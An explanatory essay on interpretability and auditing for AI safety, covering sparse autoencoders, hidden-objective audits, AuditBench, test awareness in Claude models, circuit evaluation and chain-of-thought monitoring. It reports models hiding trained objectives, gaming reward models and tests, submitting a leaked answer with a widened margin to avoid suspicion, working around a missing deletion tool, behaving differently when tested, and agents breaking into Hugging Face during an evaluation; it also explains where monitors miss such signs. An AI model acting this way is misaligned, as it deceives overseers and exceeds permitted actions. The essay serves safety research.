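In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a simple probe on a model's raw activations detected harmful intent in users' requests better than probes restricted to a sparse autoencoder's features, particularly on kinds of request absent from the training data. An autoencoder doesn't reproduce the activations perfectly, and the part it loses may include information the probe needs. After these results, the team gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

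That comparison put the autoencoders at a slight disadvantage, because the team already knew what it wanted to detect. Autoencoders are mainly attractive for finding faults that nobody has described, and testing them for this requires an audit by people who don't know what is wrong.

### Auditing a model with a hidden aim

Anthropic's researchers ran such a test and reported it in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published in March 2025. They trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal that it aimed to exploit these flaws.

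Four teams who knew none of this then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the aim, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. This is encouraging, but the successful teams had the training data as well as the internals, and someone who finds a training document about chocolate in recipes may not need to look inside the model.

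In a newer experiment, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested different sets of tools separately. They trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses each time. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right.

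With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%, and it didn't look inside the model. It had a second language model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. Tools that read or changed the internals gave mixed results, which depended on how the researchers had trained the models:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Change from internal tools, standard training against confession | Change from internal tools, stronger training against confession |
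|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| From example conversations | Almost none | −3.8 points |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in one case. One of the models was sceptical of proposed AI regulation, and the agent discovered this by conversation in only 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 of 16 when the sparse autoencoders gave it features about regulation and criticism of governments to follow up, and in 15 of 16 with each of two tools that only varied the prompts.

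More information sometimes made the agent less successful. Steering a model towards honesty led it to admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads, so its success rate fell to 22.3%. In another case, the autoencoder highlighted features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. These features were a good clue that the model was writing fake solutions that merely contained the expected test answers, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the clue. The people who tested image classifiers and census models also had trouble using visible clues to work out what might be wrong.

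These results may understate what the tools can do, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might use the clues better. They may also overstate it, because narrow training of this kind can leave unusually clear traces, and an agent that made nine false accusations and one correct one still counted as successful. Reading outputs isn't always enough either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which auditors who could see only the outputs failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

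### What Anthropic found before release

Anthropic's system cards show what these tools contribute before a company releases a model. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic compared features at several stages of training and saw no particularly concerning pattern. The same comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 2025, had shown a dramatic increase in features related to being tested. Anthropic still released Sonnet 4.5 and reported the increase in its system card.

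If a model behaves differently when its activity indicates a test, good test results may not carry over to real use. To measure this for Opus 4.6, the researchers followed three steps:

1. They recorded the activations for a sentence describing an AI in a test, and for one describing an AI in a conversation.
2. They subtracted the second set from the first, which left a pattern for "this is a test".
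3. They suppressed that pattern while they ran the behavioural tests again.

With the pattern suppressed, Opus 4.6 cooperated moderately more often with misuse and harmful instructions, though it still misbehaved less than Sonnet 4.5. In tests for blackmail and sabotage, misbehaviour stayed near zero. Anthropic suggests that the ordinary tests may make the model look somewhat safer than it is, or that recognising a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the experiment removed a useful safeguard. The outside commentator thezvi agrees with Anthropic, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the problem isn't distorting the results much yet.

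In April 2026, Anthropic found signs of test awareness in 7.6% of Claude Mythos Preview's turns during automated audits, compared with only seven of about 2,700 turns in ordinary coding sessions. In most of those audit turns, neither the answer nor the reasoning text mentioned a test, so someone who read only the text would have missed the signs. This is the best argument for looking inside the model. But the measurement is rough. It came from a language model that describes activations in words, and Anthropic warns that these descriptions may include invented details. The results also agreed only weakly with those of a separate probe.

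Anthropic also monitored features while it trained Mythos Preview. Software picked out transcripts in which features for concepts such as deception were unusually active, and researchers reviewed the most worrying ones. In one transcript, the model was supposed to delete files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active at the time. Rewarding this behavior might teach a model to work around restrictions.

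Anthropic writes that it "sometimes mitigated" training problems that this monitoring revealed. This is the most direct evidence in these cards that an interpretability finding changed a model. It doesn't show how many problems Anthropic mitigated, whether the final model failed less often as a result, or whether searching the transcripts would have found the same problems.

In several cases, a simpler method gave the answer. When Anthropic tried to find out why some overeager behaviour had increased during training, it had difficulty linking the change to particular features. A plain search of the training data for key phrases traced some of it. In another case, an early version of Mythos Preview came across the answer to a task by accident and submitted it with a wider margin of error to avoid suspicion. Features for cheating and avoiding suspicion were active, but the model had also written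 out the plan in its reasoning text. The internals did add evidence that the exposure was an accident, since no worrying feature was active during the search that exposed the answer.

The tools also helped to diagnose a fault in Opus 4.6. The model worked out that the answer to a geometry problem was 24, yet repeatedly wrote 48. Researchers traced this to a feature that promoted "48" and was active as soon as the model had read the problem. The training data had the wrong answer, and the model had apparently memorised it. Anyone who checked the training answer by hand would also have found the mistake, but the tools linked it to the model's behaviour.

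A feature's label can be a poor guide to its effect. When the researchers greatly amplified a feature for "unsafe and risky code", an early version of Mythos Preview refused to continue instead of taking more risks. Amplifying calm and relaxed emotions made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less. Suppressing "bad" features and amplifying pleasant ones might therefore make a model less safe, so developers would need to test its behaviour afterwards.

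None of these findings appears to have decided a release. According to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026), Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview to selected companies because the model was too good at finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic later cited a model's powerful capabilities as the reason for releasing it in two forms, Claude Fable 5 with extra safeguards and Claude Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners. In its September card for their successors, Anthropic attributes increased uncertainty to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Companies learned about those capabilities and incidents by observing what the models did.

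### Circuits that leave out the mistakes

Features alone don't show how a model produces an answer. To learn that, researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the network that performs a particular task. They test a candidate circuit by replacing the activity of everything outside it, for example with average values, and checking whether the model's answers stay the same.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, noticed that this test says little about errors, because a model that is good at a task makes few. They studied GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". In one test set, the model was wrong on 225 of 26,000 prompts, or 0.87%. The best-known circuit for this task, which researchers had worked out by hand, gave the model's answer on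 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. At that error rate, the overall agreement is

$$0.9913\times0.995+0.0087\times0.152\approx0.988$$

The circuit is mostly useless for explaining why the model fails, because it gives the right answer on most of the failures. A researcher who looked only at the 98.8% would miss this and think the circuit was almost a complete explanation. Circuits found by three automated methods had the same weakness. The four circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of its correct answers and 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors.

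The researchers were able to recover many of the missing computations from the network. Restoring 63 omitted pieces raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. The weakness also wasn't universal. On a task about completing descriptions of computer code, one circuit reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers. In larger models, part of the gap came from close decisions, which a circuit is more likely to get wrong whether or not the model was right. But the finding gives auditors a good reason to ask how well an explanation covers the failures instead of accepting an average.

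### Reading the reasoning text

In chain-of-thought reading, a person, or more often a second language model, checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. This requires no access to activations. The text is far easier to understand than 131,000 features, but it may leave out what determined the answer.

A language model's explanation of its answer can leave out what influenced that answer. Turpin and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They put the correct option first in every example question, which made models more likely to choose the first option in the next question. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the order. Newer models trained to reason at length do better but are still unreliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers asked questions with and without a hint.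 When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

Someone relying on Claude's text would therefore have missed the hint's influence about three times in four. The miss rate may be lower on longer tasks, since a model can copy a hint without reasoning but may need to write down the intermediate steps of a hard problem.

The text could also mislead if its words had a hidden meaning for the model. Anthropic tested this for Opus 4.6 by training a basic model on 11,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning, either in the original wording or paraphrased. Both versions led to very similar scores on a mathematics competition, so the useful content was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words. After a similar test on Mythos Preview, Anthropic cautioned that even without hidden meanings, the text may still leave out information a monitor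 would need.

The reliability of this method can also change from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability, or how well a reader can tell from the reasoning text what a model is doing, had decreased in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. A company that relies on reading this text therefore has to measure monitorability again for every new model.

Li and colleagues tried to improve the explanations themselves by training a language model to describe its own features. When compared with existing labels, its descriptions scored 76 out of 100, while a method that copied the label of the most similar known feature scored 58.5. A different model of about the same size, trained in the same way to describe the first model's features, scored 70, so a model may have some advantage in describing itself. But the existing labels came from an automated interpretability method,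 and a model trained on them may also learn that method's mistakes.

Reasoning text has helped people find out why something went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the agents' behaviour and reasoning in August. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers. A developer can use that diagnosis to redesign an evaluation, but it came after the harm. OpenAI says it didn't work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

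### How much to expect from interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that interpretability should aim to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI models and cites the hidden-objective experiment as an early sign that this is possible. He also notes that a lack of explanations keeps AI out of some regulated uses, such as mortgage decisions, so his argument for safety includes a commercial interest in compliance.

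Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that nobody can explain a system with so many interacting parts briefly enough for a person to follow, and that years of effort have produced little of practical use. They cite DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders as support. They would still look inside models, but would study broad patterns of activity and how these relate to behaviour rather than tracing individual mechanisms.

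The evidence since then fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's view of mechanisms better than Amodei's timetable. The circuits for GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, missed most of its errors, and internal tools seldom beat varied prompting in AuditBench. Google's probes work in a product, but they detect a broad pattern without explaining the mechanism. Still, Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument doesn't show that a partial explanation is worthless. Anthropic didn't need a complete explanation of Mythos Preview to notice that its internal activity often indicated a test when its text didn't.

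Neel Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-authored the Gemini probes paper. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), he argues that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to be reliable enough alone, and that developers should use interpretability as one safeguard among several.

How much a second safeguard adds depends on whether it catches what the first one misses:

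$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{tests miss})\times P(\text{interpretability misses}\mid\text{tests miss})$$

Suppose behavioural tests miss 20 of 100 dangerous models. If interpretability catches half of those 20, ten remain. If it mostly catches models the tests already caught, and finds only two of the 20, then 18 remain, even though its overall detection rate may look impressive. The unspoken signs of a test illustrate the first case, and the reasoning text that revealed the leaked answer illustrates the second.

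In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether understanding models makes them safer. They think mechanistic methods can support behavioural tests, but they are unsure whether current methods are suited to the most serious failures. They also list false confidence as a risk. A laboratory would run that risk if it cut its behavioural tests because a scan of the model's internals found no problems.
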